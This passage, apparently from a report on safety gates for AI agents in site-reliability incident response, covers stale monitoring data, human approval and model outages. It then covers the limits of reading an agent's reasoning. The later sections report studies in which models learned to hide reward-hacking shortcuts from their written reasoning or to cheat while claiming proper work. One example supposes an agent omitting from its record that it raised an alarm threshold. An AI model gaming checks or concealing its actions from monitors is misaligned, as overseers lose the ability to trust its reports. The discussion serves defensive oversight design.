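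A safety gate needs working monitoring, accurate maps of which systems depend on which, and a connection to the machines it controls. An outage can take away all three. Suppose the gate's traffic figures are ten minutes old and show 60 units at each of three sites, but the true load is now 70. The gate calculates that draining one site will put 90 units on each of the other two, and approves it. The drain actually puts 105 on each, and both fail.

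The gate should therefore check how old its data is and refuse a drain if it cannot get fresh figures. It can still allow actions that are safe without them, such as pausing a release. The gate and the stop button should also run on separate infrastructure from the services they protect. Otherwise an outage in those services could leave engineers unable to stop an agent.

Even with current data, the risk estimate may be wrong because the emergency is unlike the conditions the estimate was based on. The three-site example assumes that each site can handle 100 units. If a broken cache, like the one Palcuie described at Anthropic, makes each request more work, a site's real capacity may be only 80. Putting 90 on it would then cause a failure, even though the gate's arithmetic is correct. In the October 2025 outage, AWS could not start new machines, although adding machines would have looked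 low-risk on almost any list.

Google's gate handles some of this uncertainty by requiring a person's approval when conditions look abnormal. But in a large outage, conditions look abnormal almost everywhere, so many requests may arrive at once, when engineers are busiest. The organisation has to decide beforehand what the agent does if nobody answers. Doing nothing is a reasonable default for a drain, but the agent should probably stop a process that is destroying data if it can restart the process later.

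The AI model itself may also be down. *How do you respond when your AI tooling and models fail?*, a webinar announcement from the software company incident.io, describes models as a single point of failure that most engineering teams have not planned for. A model provider can go offline, limit how many requests a customer may send, or change how a model behaves. Request limits could be a particular problem in a widespread outage, when thousands of customers' agents start investigating at the same time.

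Google's principles include continuity plans for AI failures, according to *How Google SRE Is Using Agentic AI to Improve Operations* (2026), a summary of the shorter article by Malesevic and Heiser. One possible plan is to switch to another company's model. A human should approve that model's actions at first, unless it has passed the same tests that the first model passed to get its permissions. Ordinary scripts and engineers who still practise without AI are a more dependable last resort.

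A model can also fail halfway through a repair. If it stops a service and then loses its connection, something else has to restart the service. A mechanical undo program like Stratus's can do this without a model. Any lock the agent holds should also expire, or it could prevent engineers from taking over.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

Google relies partly on reading what its agents write as they work. Each agent has to record the evidence it used, the explanations it considered, its reasons for choosing an action and how confident it is.

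An agent's record of its actions and reasoning helps most when the agent makes an honest mistake. If the record shows that the agent blamed a release that happened after the errors began, an engineer can spot the mistake at once. The record helps less if the agent leaves out something it did, such as raising an alarm's threshold to clear it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives a reason for caution. Google examined a small training run, not part of any production model, that penalised the model for openly discussing, in its written reasoning, shortcuts for getting a good score without properly doing the task. The model's use of shortcut-related words fell by 61%, but features of its solutions that suggested shortcuts rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the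 run.

Someone reading the reasoning would therefore have seen about 89 of every 100 shortcuts at the start and 64 at the end. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

The experiment suggests a risk in grading an agent's reasoning, as Google does with a second AI model. Grades are useful for finding bugs, but if a company also trained its agent to get better grades, the agent might learn to write reasoning that scores well while acting as before. The experiment did not involve incident response, however, and most of the shortcuts remained visible.

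Reasoning can become misleading even without such a penalty. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments in which openly available models learned to cheat during training. When the researchers added a common training term that discourages a model from drifting far from its original behaviour, the model still cheated, but its reasoning described solving the problem properly.

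Future models may also write down less of their reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps. If the model doesn't write out part of its reasoning, an engineer cannot check that part by reading.

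An agent's permission to act should depend on facts that other software can check. Before the action, that software can calculate whether two sites have room for a third site's traffic, regardless of what the agent wrote about its plan. Afterwards, it can measure whether users' requests are succeeding, which the agent cannot fake by raising an alarm's threshold. These checks would not reveal why an agent chose a bad action, so engineers should still keep a record of its reasoning for the investigation.
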